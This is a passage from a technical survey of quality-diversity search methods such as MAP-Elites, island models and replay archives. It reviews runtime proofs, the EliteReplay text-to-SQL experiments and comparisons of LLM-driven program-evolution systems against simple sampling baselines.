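A huge grid can weaken the search as well as use too much memory. On a simulated six-legged robot, the grid and Voronoi versions both found gaits of about 0.47 metres per second with a descriptor of six numbers. With 24 numbers, the grid had nearly 17 million cells and its best gait fell to 0.16 metres per second, while 10,000 Voronoi cells still gave 0.44. In a grid that large, most new solutions land in empty cells, where they are kept without having to beat an existing solution, and the algorithm rarely picks the best elites as parents. At the other extreme, an archive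 with one cell is a simple hill climber.

Choosing the number of cells is harder for descriptors such as embeddings. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) uses embeddings of 2,560 numbers and notes that it is hard to predict how much of such a space the solutions will occupy. Too many cells lower quality, while too few lower diversity. Voronoi cells also don't compensate for a poor descriptor. If an embedding places a paraphrase far from the original, the paraphrase gets its own cell.

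### How long it takes to fill the cells

Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, proved how long MAP-Elites takes to fill a grid when the solutions are strings of $n$ bits and the descriptor is the number of 1s, which gives $n+1$ cells.

Suppose the stored string with the fewest 1s has $i$ of them. The algorithm can fill the next cell down by picking that string, with probability at least $1/(n+1)$, and flipping exactly one of its 1s, with probability at least $i/(en)$. The average wait is therefore at most $en(n+1)/i$ steps. Adding these waits in both directions gives a total of order $n^2 \log n$. For 30 bits and a first string with fifteen 1s, filling all 31 cells takes at most about 17,000 steps on average. This bound applies to every fitness function, because the algorithm stores any solution that falls in an empty cell.

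Larger cells make this slower. If each cell covers two neighbouring counts of 1s, the bound rises to order $n^3$, and if each covers three, to order $n^4$. An elite may sit at the far edge of its cell, so a single mutation has to flip two or three 1s to reach the next cell. When fitness is the number of 1s, selection pushes every elite to that far edge. So although too many cells can weaken selection, too few can remove the small steps that a search needs.

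Filling a cell is also much easier than finding its best solution. With 30 bits, the middle cell contains 155 million strings. The two tasks are the same only if all strings in a cell are equally good, as in TwoMax, where fitness depends only on the number of 1s. On TwoMax, MAP-Elites finds both peaks in order $n^2 \log n$ steps, as do the successful niche methods with a population of $n+1$.

That result depends on a descriptor that fits the problem. The proof no longer applies if the meanings of 0 and 1 are swapped at a few positions. In *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) likewise found that performance depends on how well the descriptor aligns with the measure of quality.

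### Finding one good solution

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) examined whether keeping many kinds of solution helps when only the best one matters. In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, they compared MAP-Elites with a plain evolutionary algorithm that replaces its worst member whenever a child scores higher. Both used the same mutation, and the plain algorithm's population was as large as the archive.

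One of their problems is to choose at most $k$ sets that together cover as many elements as possible. A small case uses two groups of points, 11 in one and 19 in the other, with a line joining each point to every point in the other group. The task is to choose 11 points that touch as many of the 209 lines as possible. The best choice is the whole smaller group, which touches all of them.

Choosing 11 points from the larger group touches only 121 lines, but the search can get stuck on this choice. Exchanging one or two of them for points in the smaller group lowers the score to 119, exchanging three brings it back to 121, and only exchanging four or more improves it. If the plain algorithm's population consists of copies of this choice, a mutation has to make at least four exchanges at once to improve the score, which happens about once in 13 million attempts.

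MAP-Elites can avoid the trap by using the number of chosen points as its descriptor. In the cell for one point, a point from the smaller group touches 19 lines and beats a point from the larger group, which touches 11. The best pair touches 38 lines, and the pattern continues up to 11 points. Each of these elites is one added point away from the next. They are poor solutions to the full task, but they do not compete with the trap, which is in the cell for 11 points.

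The general proof follows the same path, starting from the empty set, which MAP-Elites reaches in order $n^2 \log n$ steps. From any elite, some single addition closes at least $1/k$ of the gap to the optimal score. After $k$ additions, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the gap remains, which is less than 37%, so the solution reaches at least 63% of the optimum. Each addition takes at most $en(n+1)$ steps on average, and a worse solution can never replace an elite in its cell along the way. Qian and colleagues also construct cases in which the plain algorithm needs exponential time on average to get much beyond half the optimum.

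They prove a similar result for set cover, where the task is to cover all $m$ elements at the lowest cost. MAP-Elites, with the number of covered elements as its descriptor, quickly finds a solution that costs at most $\ln m + 1$ times the minimum. In one case, the plain algorithm needs exponential time on average to find one that costs less than $2^{m+1}/m$ times the minimum.

These lower bounds are weaker evidence against the plain algorithm than they seem, because they come from extremely rare runs. In the proof, one member of the initial population is in the trap, all the others are worse, and the algorithm copies the trapped member until it fills the population. The chance of this shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, but the wait that follows grows even faster, so the average running time is enormous. Restarting stuck runs might avoid most of that wait. Because the theorem doesn't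 show that a typical run fails, the guarantee for MAP-Elites is the stronger part of the result.

### EliteReplay

In October 2026, Moussa and colleagues used MAP-Elites to address the loss of strategies during GRPO training. Their method, EliteReplay, builds an archive with the frozen base model and replays the archive's contents throughout training. The task is text-to-SQL, in which a model reads a question about a database and writes a query to answer it. A program runs the query and compares the result with that of a reference query.

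Moussa and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B-Base as the base model and 5,000 training questions from the BIRD benchmark. They built a separate archive for each of 1,000 of these questions. The base model first wrote eight queries per question. A second, larger model (the labeller) then listed up to eight approaches that might work, and the search chose one that the archive didn't yet contain as the target. The base model received this target and a correct query, preferably one that used a different approach, and wrote a new query. After eight rounds of eight attempts, each question had 72 candidates, including the first eight.

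Only correct queries could enter the archive. The program placed each one according to its structure and the approach it used, not the one requested. Since every stored query was correct, the archive kept the shortest one in each cell. The 72,000 candidates yielded 38,139 correct queries in 2,708 cells. Moussa and colleagues selected 1,500 of these for replay.

Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

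$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,L_{\text{replay}}, \qquad L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $E$ is a batch of stored queries, and $|y|$ is the length of a query in tokens. The replay term raises the probability of stored queries directly. Moussa and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.05 and trained for 100 steps, each with 128 questions, eight answers per question and 128 stored queries.

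GRPO loses rare strategies because it can reinforce a strategy only when the model samples it, and a strategy B with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight. Replay corrects this by training on stored B answers even when the model doesn't sample B. Each replayed answer raises B's logit in proportion to $1-\pi(B)$, here 99%, so the increase is larger for rarer strategies.

The table shows results on BIRD questions outside the training set. The last column is U@128, the number of distinct correct strategies. MaxRL is a variant of GRPO that gives more weight to hard questions.

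| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 | Correct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.3 | 73.6 | – |
| GRPO | 52–56 | 67.9 | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 52–56 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| EliteReplay | 52.5 | 74.8 | 9.1 |
| Replay of plain samples | 51.7 | 75.6 | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the archive, then GRPO | 56.9 | 68.5 | 3.0 |

EliteReplay found about 50% more strategies than MaxRL, the strongest baseline, with similar pass@128. Two other methods meant to preserve variety did worse, both ending at 68–69% on pass@128. One was SetPO, which adds a bonus for differing from the group, and the other came from *The Choice of Divergence*. The latter replayed one base-model answer for each of 301 questions that the base model already solved reliably, so the replay couldn't preserve a second strategy for any of them.

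Moussa and colleagues also checked which of the base model's strategies survived. On questions where the base model had at least two correct strategies, EliteReplay still produced 62% of those strategies, compared with 34–39% for the baselines. Some of the apparent losses are due to chance. Even an unchanged model would score below 100%, because a strategy with a probability of 1 in 128 has only a 63% chance of appearing in a second set of 128 answers.

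The advantage was larger on Spider, a benchmark with databases that the model had not seen in training. EliteReplay reached a pass@128 of 93.2%, against 86.9% for the best baseline, and averaged 9.4 correct strategies against 5.3. It also had the highest pass@1, at 78.6%.

More surprisingly, training on database queries raised pass@1 on MATH500 from 28.3% to 35.5%, while three of the baselines fell to 25–27%. Moussa and colleagues suggest that replay acts as rehearsal and limits forgetting. That would explain why the score didn't fall, but not the seven-point rise.

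### Questions with two readings

Extra strategies are most useful when they lead to different answers that could each be right. For example, one question in the AmbiQT benchmark asks for the average earnings of all poker players. The database contains both the individual earnings and a precomputed average, so a query could reasonably use either.

Moussa and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 500 ambiguous questions and measured how often those answers included a correct query for both readings. The base model's answers did so for 37.0% of the questions, and GRPO's for only 4.2%. The best baseline reached 14.2% and EliteReplay reached 27.0%, which closed more than half of the gap between that baseline and the base model.

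The benefit was probably indirect. Only queries that matched the reference result could enter the archive, so if two readings of a training question gave different results, the archive could not keep both. Replay seems to have preserved a general tendency to write varied queries. To use that variety, a system still has to detect that the answers disagree and ask the user which reading they intended.

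### Archive search or plain sampling?

In the most informative control, Moussa and colleagues replaced the archive with ordinary samples. They used another 72,000 queries to sample the base model directly, selected 1,500 correct samples and replayed them in the same way. Pass@128 was 75.6%, slightly higher than with the archive, but the number of strategies fell from 9.1 to 7.4. Replaying ordinary samples therefore accounts for about 70% of the gain in strategies over GRPO and all of the gain in pass@128.

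The archive did contain more variety. Moussa and colleagues compared pairs of stored queries for the same question and found that 66% of pairs in the archive used different strategies, against 46% of pairs among the plain samples. The difference mattered more without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the base model on the archive alone gave a pass@128 of 74.6%, 8 to 9 points higher than fine-tuning on plain samples. But pass@1 was at most 37%.

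Replay also had to continue during reinforcement learning. When Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the archive first and then switched to GRPO, the model lost strategies again, ending with 3.0 per question, the same as with GRPO alone. The weight on replay, $\mu$, mattered less. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.15 lowered pass@1 from 53.4% to 50.3%, while pass@128 stayed between 73% and 75%.

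### Limits of the evidence

All these results come from one 4-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, most of the drop in pass@256 came after step 150, so replay still needs to be tested in longer runs.

SQL also makes strategies unusually easy to identify, but even there the counts include minor variants. In one example, Moussa and colleagues count five ways of finding professionals who had never treated a dog, but acknowledge that two of them only add elements around the same operation. In mathematics, the cells would depend more heavily on a model's labels. If the model splits one strategy into two, it wastes a cell, and if it merges two strategies, the archive discards one of them.

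The evaluator can also let bad solutions into the archive, because it counts a query as correct if it gives the right result on one database, even though the query might fail on another. A shorter query may replace such a lucky match in a crowded cell, but the match may remain in a rarely filled cell because it has no competitor, and replay then trains the model to repeat it.

Building the archive also takes a lot of computation. The 100 training steps generated 102,400 answers, and the 72,000 candidates for the archive added 70% to that, not counting the labeller's work. The control with plain samples had the same generation budget, but GRPO and MaxRL did not. The replay set still covered only 780 of the 1,000 questions, with an average of 1.9 queries each.

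Finally, a fixed archive can't save a strategy that the model discovers during training. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) updates a MAP-Elites archive alongside GRPO, but the archive stores training problems instead of solutions. Its cells are settings such as "environmental" or "scientific". A problem's score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving it, so problems that the model solves half the time score highest. The same arrangement could store newly found solutions, but the labeller would have to label them throughout training.

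### One question at test time

MAP-Elites normally needs many evaluations (Mouret, 2018, *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*). The maze experiments with Voronoi cells used 200,000 evaluations per run. A language model answering a single question may have a few dozen attempts, so its archive has to be small, with perhaps one cell for each plausible approach.

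The construction of EliteReplay's archive gives an idea of what such a budget can buy, since it was a separate search for each question.

| Attempts per question | Average number of filled cells |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.1 |
| 24 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 2.1 |
| 72 | 2.7 |

After 72 attempts, a typical question had two or three distinct correct queries, which is enough to offer a user alternatives or to choose the fastest one. If any correct query will do, the search can stop at the first one and doesn't need an archive.

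On hard questions, the model may not find any correct answer at first. If scoring is right-or-wrong and the archive admits only correct answers, the archive then stays empty and provides no parents. With partial credit, such as the share of tests passed, the archive can keep the best unfinished attempt for each approach, and the model can return to any of them. This case is closest to the proof by Qian and colleagues, where small sets that were poor solutions led step by step to a good one. Without an evaluator, a program can still sort answers by approach, but it has no basis for choosing which one to keep in each cell.

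## Islands, and whether population structure pays in LLM-driven search

An island model protects variety by splitting the population into islands, subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange solutions (migration). Unlike an archive, it doesn't need a rule for sorting solutions into cells. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the best-known systems that search for programs with a large language model (LLM), both use islands. But in experiments published in 2026, much simpler searches often did as well.

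### Isolation and migration

Isolation helps when a promising solution turns out to be a dead end. Suppose a search has to get past ten forks in a row. At each fork, both directions improve the score at first, but only one keeps improving it. A single search chooses correctly at every fork once in 1,024 attempts on average. With ten islands, the result depends on when they exchange solutions.

| Migration between ten islands | Result at each fork | Chance of passing all ten |
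|---|---|---|
| None | Each island depends on its own luck | 1.0% |
| After dead ends become apparent | One correct island is enough, because its solution spreads to the rest | 99.0% |
| Before dead ends become apparent | All islands copy whichever one improves first | 0.1% |

Islands without migration are independent restarts, and islands with too much migration are one big population. In 2010, Jörg Lässig and Dirk Sudholt constructed a problem and proved that islands with migration solve it in polynomial time, while isolated islands and a single population both need exponential time. They designed the problem to have this property, so the proof doesn't establish how often real problems have it.

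The topology, meaning which islands send solutions to which, also affects how fast a solution spreads. With tournaments of two, the best solution fills a single population of 1,000 in about thirteen generations. Dividing that population into ten islands of 100 on a one-way ring can slow this down. If each island sends a copy of its best solution to the next one every 25 generations, and no island finds anything better, the solution fills the tenth island after about 234 generations. If every island sends copies to all the others at the same interval, this takes about 34 generations. On a ring with migration in every generation, it takes about 18, so the islands do little to slow its spread.

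Even a few migrants can be too many. For equally fit candidates, a formula from the geneticist Sewall Wright gives the share of variety that lies between islands instead of within them:

$$F \approx \frac{1}{1+2M}$$

Here $M$ is the average number of migrants that each island receives per generation. With one migrant every ten generations, 83% of the variety lies between islands. With one per generation it is 33%, and with ten it is 5%. The formula doesn't include island size, so ten migrants per generation mix islands of 1,000 about as thoroughly as islands of 100.

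In LLM-driven search, the islands usually also share the model that writes the programs. Stopping migration keeps programs from moving between islands, but the model can still propose its most common idea on every island.

### Islands of answers and split trees

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes Mind Evolution, which applies islands to answers in ordinary language, such as travel plans. A program checks each plan and returns a score with written comments, and the model uses the comments to combine and revise plans. Four islands evolve for up to ten generations. Copies of the best plans move from each island to the next in a ring, and every few generations good plans from elsewhere replace the populations of the weakest islands.

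The paper compared this with two other ways of using Gemini 1.5 Flash. One sampled up to 800 independent plans and kept the best. The other revised ten plans separately, using the same kind of comments.

| Task | Independent samples | Separate revision | Mind Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 55.6% | 82.8% | 95.6% |
| Trip planning | 77.2% | 74.4% | 96.2% |
| Meeting planning | 69.4% | 62.0% | 85.0% |

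On TravelPlanner, revision with comments accounts for most of the gain over plain sampling. On the other two tasks, revising plans separately did worse than sampling, so the gain must come from choosing and combining plans across the population. This is good evidence for evolving a population, but these comparisons can't distinguish the effect of the islands from that of selection and recombination.

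Tree search can use isolation too. In beam search, a model writes a solution step by step while a second model scores the unfinished attempts. Suppose the search keeps four attempts and writes four continuations of each. It then keeps the best four of all 16 continuations, which can all descend from one promising opening. Diverse verifier tree search, from Hugging Face's *Scaling Test-Time Compute with Open Models* (2024), instead splits the tree into four independent subtrees and keeps the best of the four continuations in each.

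On competition mathematics with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary beam search with four attempts matched the best of 16 plain samples. But with large budgets, it did worse than plain sampling on easier problems because it committed to one path too early. Splitting the tree into isolated parts helped on easy and medium problems when the budget was large, but ordinary beam search was better when the budget was small. Isolation uses part of the budget on weaker paths, which leaves too little for stronger ones when the budget is small.

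### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, evolves a short function inside a fixed program. Each island groups its functions by their scores on individual test inputs, so two functions with the same total can belong to different groups. To make a new function, the system picks two from one island, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them in a prompt in order of quality and asks the model for the next version.

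FunSearch's islands exchange solutions only through resets. Every four hours, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island. With ten islands, at most five of the original lines of descent remain after the first reset. A solution can therefore take over the whole search, but only over many hours.

AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, evolves whole programs. Its prompts contain earlier programs with their scores, and the model answers with edits to one of them. Its creators say a combination of MAP-Elites and island models inspired its program database, but they did not publish the code, the number of islands, the migration rule or the features that define the cells. They tested the system without evolution, or without context in the prompt, but not without the islands or the archive. We therefore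 can't learn much from AlphaEvolve's discoveries about whether those two parts matter.

OpenEvolve is an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into separate design choices. OpenEvolve usually picks the parent program from a list of the best programs and sometimes from the full history. It also adds other programs to the prompt as inspiration, drawn from a MAP-Elites grid so that they differ. Several islands can run this process at once, with good programs occasionally migrating between them.

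### Evidence that the parts help

Many of the tests use the same problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, reached 2.63598 with only 150 programs, as Lange, Imajuku and Cetin report in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025).

ShinkaEvolve chooses parents by their score and by how often it has already used them. A program's weight is

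$$w = \frac{1}{1+n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(F-m)}}$$

where $F$ is its score, $m$ is the median score, $n$ is the number of children it already has and $\lambda$ is 10. A program that scores 0.1 above the median but has nine children gets a weight of 0.07. An unused program at the median gets 0.5, so the search is almost seven times as likely to pick it. In tests on circle packing, always choosing the best program worked well early on but soon stalled, while weighted choice kept improving.

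ShinkaEvolve also filters out near-copies before running them. It compares the embedding of a new program with those of the programs on the same island. If any similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model can judge whether the new program is meaningfully different. The embedding filter improved results substantially, but the language-model judge added little. Embeddings were found to be poor at recognising strategies, but this filter only has to catch programs that are almost identical. Generating each rejected program still uses tokens, so counting only the programs that the evaluator runs overstates the filter's benefit.

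These results don't include the number of runs per condition, so it is hard to tell how much is due to chance. They also don't measure the effect of migration. The published settings for circle packing list two islands with a migration rate of zero, so no programs moved between them.

*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It gives each island its own MAP-Elites archive and arranges the islands in a ring. A solution can migrate only once, and each island's best solution never migrates, which slows the takeover of the whole population by one solution and its descendants. The paper compares CodeEvolve with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on nine problems, running each system three times per problem with the same model (Qwen3-Coder-30B) and budget. CodeEvolve had the best average on six problems and the best single result on six.

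Assumpção and colleagues also removed parts of CodeEvolve, again with three runs per condition. On packing 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score. Evolution without CodeEvolve's special operators did not, and neither did prompting the model repeatedly with the original program. Showing the model two or three other programs for inspiration mattered more than showing it a program's ancestors. They report that MAP-Elites and the choice of migration topology were also key to beating AlphaEvolve.

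Three runs can't support fine distinctions, though. If two methods are equally good, all three runs of the first will beat all three runs of the second 5% of the time. That is the clearest result such a test can produce, and among several comparisons, one could easily look that clear by chance. AlphaEvolve's score is also a misleading threshold, because a tiny difference can separate success from failure: CodeEvolve's best packing beat it by 0.06%.

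*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which earlier programs to build on. With Qwen3-32B, random choice initially did better than MAP-Elites but later fell behind. UCB1, which favours programs that score well or that the search has rarely tried, reached high scores faster than MAP-Elites and varied less between runs. With GPT-5-mini, the search reached a score of 2.63597 in 17 steps with UCB1 and in 79 with MAP-Elites.

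The 17-step figure seems to come from the fastest run, so the comparison may overstate the difference. Xu and colleagues report three runs per configuration in their tests of other components. For this comparison, they show the spread between runs but do not clearly state the number of runs.

ASI-Evolve attributes this to the guidance the model already gets from research literature notes and written analyses of earlier experiments. Variety among the parents adds less when that guidance already points the search in good directions. This explanation is plausible, and repeating the comparison without the guidance would test it.

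### Different models as proposers

Using several models also adds variety that islands sharing one model can't provide. Suppose model A has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set and never solves the rest, while model B has the same chance on the other half only. On average, twenty attempts per problem with A solve 44% of the set, while ten with each model solve 65%. Mixing the models gains nothing if both can solve only the same half.

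CodeEvolve's results suggest that models differ in this way. Qwen3-Coder-30B gave the better result on four of the nine problems, and a combination of two Gemini 2.5 models did on the other five. These are best results rather than averages, and some of the differences are tiny.

ShinkaEvolve learns which models to use as the search goes on. After each new program, it gives the model that wrote it a reward of

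$$u = e^{\max(F - F_0,\,0)} - 1$$

where $F$ is the new program's score and $F_0$ is the higher of the scores of its parent and the initial program. It then uses a version of UCB1 to choose the next model. The exponential is meant to favour large improvements. An improvement of 1 earns about 16 times as much as an improvement of 0.1. But late in the circle-packing search, where improvements are a few hundredths or less, the formula is almost linear and has no such effect.

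In Lange and colleagues' tests, the learned mixture of models did better than an even mixture, and both did better than a single model. They call the learned mixture's advantage significant in the text, but in the figure caption they call its gain over the even mixture slight. The single model was the small GPT-5-nano, so the mixtures may have won because they included stronger models. A fair test would compare a mixture with its best member at equal cost.

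### Simple baselines

In February 2026, Gideoni, Risi and Gal, in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether these systems need their complexity. One of their baselines samples up to 2,000 independent programs and keeps the best. In the other, sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes 20 programs, then sees three random ones that ran successfully when it writes the next 20. The process restarts from scratch after ten rounds, for up to six trials. The prompt includes the programs' scores, but the scores don't affect which programs the model sees.

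They compared both baselines with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a $20 budget per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompt, which contained little domain knowledge. ShinkaEvolve used five islands and ran once per problem.

| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |
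| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems, tied on two and lost on three, which is what one would expect from equally good methods. With one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, the result shows that ShinkaEvolve's additional parts had no large, consistent benefit at this budget, but not that conditioned sampling is better. Independent sampling lost more often than it won, which suggests that seeing earlier programs helps.

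Conditioned sampling also has population structure, since its six trials are isolated lines of search, or islands without migration. The experiment is therefore evidence against the need for elaborate selection, migration and archives, but not against the need for isolation.

The baselines also did well on other tasks. With 50 programs per method, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems from programming contests. In ten machine-learning competitions, conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six, but independent sampling beat it in only two.

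Changing the problem's formulation mattered more than changing the search. In one problem, the programs look for coefficients that make a mathematical bound as low as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight coefficients instead of four and rescaled the formula, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. None of the three methods could have made that change on its own, because the formulation was fixed.

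### Choosing the lucky candidate

Selection can also fail because the scores are noisy. Lange and colleagues evolved agent scaffolds, which are programs that make several calls to a language model and combine the answers. They tested each scaffold three times on the 30 competition mathematics questions of AIME 2024 and reported that the best one beat majority voting, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

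When Gideoni and colleagues retested the scaffolds more thoroughly, majority voting scored highest on the 2025 questions. Every scaffold found by search scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions, while majority voting dropped about 5. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling performed equally well.

Luck can explain this gap. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to 0.5 points takes about 60 runs on each question. With three runs, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points, so the highest score among 50 equally good scaffolds would be about 5 points too high on average. The harder questions also lowered majority voting's accuracy by 5 points, and the two effects together are close to the drop they observed.

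More testing can fix this, but population structure can't, because an archive or an island keeps a lucky candidate as readily as a good one. When Gideoni and colleagues retested only the most promising scaffolds and compared their full range of results, independent sampling found a scaffold that did about as well as majority voting over ten answers. They estimate that retesting only the top fifth takes half the resources of testing every scaffold thoroughly.

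### Thirty setups

Gupta and colleagues' July 2026 study is much larger. They tested 30 setups on all 12 pairings of four models and three problems, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The problems were packing 26 circles, placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem), and finding a function that does well on an autocorrelation inequality.

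Their greedy baseline repeatedly takes the best program so far and writes several variants of it. Each run generated 1,600 outputs with the Qwen models, 320 with GPT-OSS-20B and 160 with GPT-OSS-120B. They ran the baseline 100 times with each Qwen model and 30 times with each GPT-OSS model, and ran every other setup five times per combination.

No setup reliably beat the baseline across the 12 combinations. The best one, which picked a random earlier program as the parent 20% of the time, had a p-value of 0.023. With 30 independent tests, at least one p-value that low would appear by chance about half the time. Correcting for the number of tests raised the setup's p-value to 0.678. The full OpenEvolve setups ranked lowest.

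The study adds OpenEvolve's parts one at a time, so it also shows where the losses begin. The table gives average scores as percentages. The "one child" setup has the same budget as the baseline but generates one program per step, with archive and exploration settings chosen for each combination.

| Problem and model | Greedy baseline | One child | OpenEvolve, one island | OpenEvolve, 3–4 islands |
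|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, Qwen2.5-3B | 70.9 | 66.7 | 44.2 | 61.1 |
| Circles, Qwen3-4B | 85.0 | 82.4 | 70.3 | 74.0 |
| Circles, GPT-OSS-20B | 96.8 | 96.1 | 94.4 | 95.3 |
| Circles, GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3 | – | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| Heilbronn, Qwen2.5-3B | 10.7 | 20.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Heilbronn, Qwen3-4B | 32.1 | 23.3 | 58.9 | 11.6 |
| Heilbronn, GPT-OSS-20B | 83.0 | 91.8 | 65.2 | 89.2 |
| Heilbronn, GPT-OSS-120B | 77.4 | – | 75.4 | 69.4 |
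| Autocorrelation, Qwen2.5-3B | 94.1 | 93.0 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Autocorrelation, Qwen3-4B | 94.6 | 94.5 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| Autocorrelation, GPT-OSS-20B | 94.2 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| Autocorrelation, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7 | – | 91.8 | 91.8 |

The move to OpenEvolve seems to be a bigger problem than the islands. Going from one island to several raised the average in seven combinations, including all four for circle packing, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The larger losses came from moving to OpenEvolve with one island, which lowered the average in eight of the nine combinations with a direct comparison. That step adds inspiration programs from the MAP-Elites grid to the prompt. Small models may handle the longer prompts badly, which would fit Qwen2.5-3B's near-zero scores on the Heilbronn problem, but other differences in OpenEvolve's software could also be responsible.

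The evidence that OpenEvolve did worse is stronger than the evidence that any setup did better. In seven of the 12 combinations, the average for one-island OpenEvolve was lower than at least 99.9% of resampled baseline averages. But Qwen3-4B did far better on the Heilbronn problem with one-island OpenEvolve than with the baseline.

The study could easily miss moderate improvements. It compares the best of five runs with the best of five baseline runs for each combination. To count as significant, a setup's best run has to beat at least 99 of the 100 baseline runs for a Qwen model, or all 30 for a GPT-OSS model. Even if a setup produced such runs 2% of the time, which is twice the baseline's rate with Qwen, five runs would include one only about 10% of the time. Combining the 12 results helps only if a setup's advantage appears in most of them.

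### Pruning a set of searches

Gupta and colleagues found a better way to use many setups: start several and drop the weak ones early. By the halfway point, a run's score correlated strongly with its final score. They therefore simulated a search that starts 12 runs with different setups and keeps the best five after a quarter of the full run length, two after half and one after three quarters. This search uses as much compute as five full runs.

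| Use of the budget | Average score |
|---|---|
| Five runs of one randomly chosen setup | 82.49% |
| Five runs of the greedy baseline | 84.35% |
| Five different setups without pruning | 84.54% |
| Twelve different setups with pruning | 85.75% |

Almost 90% of the gain over the baseline comes from the Heilbronn problem, where scores vary most between runs. Using different setups gained only 0.19 points without pruning, and pruning added 1.21. The results don't include 12 pruned runs of the greedy baseline. If those runs did equally well, the benefit would come from early stopping and not from using different setups.

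Like FunSearch's islands, the pruned set runs separate searches and stops the weakest ones. FunSearch restarts the weak islands from a strong one, while the pruned set never exchanges programs between runs. This keeps a migrating program from taking over other runs too early, but it also means the pruned set can't combine discoveries from different runs.

### Why the results disagree

The studies that support population structure mostly rest on few runs, as do parts of the evidence against it.

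| Study | Main test | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues | Parent choice, novelty filter, model mixture | None given with the results |
| Assumpção and colleagues | Parts of CodeEvolve, comparison with other systems | 3 |
| Xu and colleagues | MAP-Elites, UCB1, random choice | Repeated, number unclear |
| Gideoni and colleagues | ShinkaEvolve against two baselines | 1 ShinkaEvolve run per problem |
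| Gupta and colleagues | 30 setups against a greedy baseline | 5, with 30 or 100 for the baseline |

Prompts are another cause. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as which optimisation methods to try. ShinkaEvolve reached its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. A difference this large would arise by chance 20% of the time, so it is only suggestive. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse. Comparing systems that each use their own prompt therefore tests the prompts as well as the search.

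Short budgets put islands at a disadvantage, because isolation hurts the search immediately but helps only after some lines have stalled. With 160 outputs and four islands, each island gets 40. FunSearch used on the order of a million samples per problem. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger budgets and point to later work on formal proofs, in which a very simple search competed with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment, though that is still far from FunSearch's scale.

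The choice of problems also matters. Circle packing appears in all five studies, and good models come close to the best known score with almost any search. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 96.8% with the greedy baseline. Its best programs choose the circles' centres, calculate the best radii and then improve the centres by local search. Much of the searching then happens inside the program, which leaves little for the outer search to improve. Qwen2.5-3B mostly adjusted fixed layouts instead.

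In Gupta and colleagues' tests on the autocorrelation problem, OpenEvolve with four islands averaged 93.8%, slightly below the baseline's 94.2%, even though the problem looks ideal for islands. GPT-OSS-20B's baseline runs fell into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group. Programs in the low group usually changed the function in small steps, while many in the high group took much larger ones. Separate islands could in principle explore both approaches, but the budget of 320 outputs may have been too small, or the model may have proposed small steps on every island.

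Finally, evolutionary algorithms use islands and archives to protect variety, but a pretrained model already supplies much of it, because it can propose a lost strategy again the next time it writes a program from scratch. This would explain why Gideoni and colleagues' baselines did well with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It doesn't explain why OpenEvolve did badly with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, which presumably propose fewer strategies and so should benefit more from islands and archives. Those models may be too weak to use the varied programs that an archive puts in their prompts. CodeEvolve's gains with a 30-billion-parameter model suggest that population structure might help most with models of intermediate strength, but the systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

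### A test that could settle it

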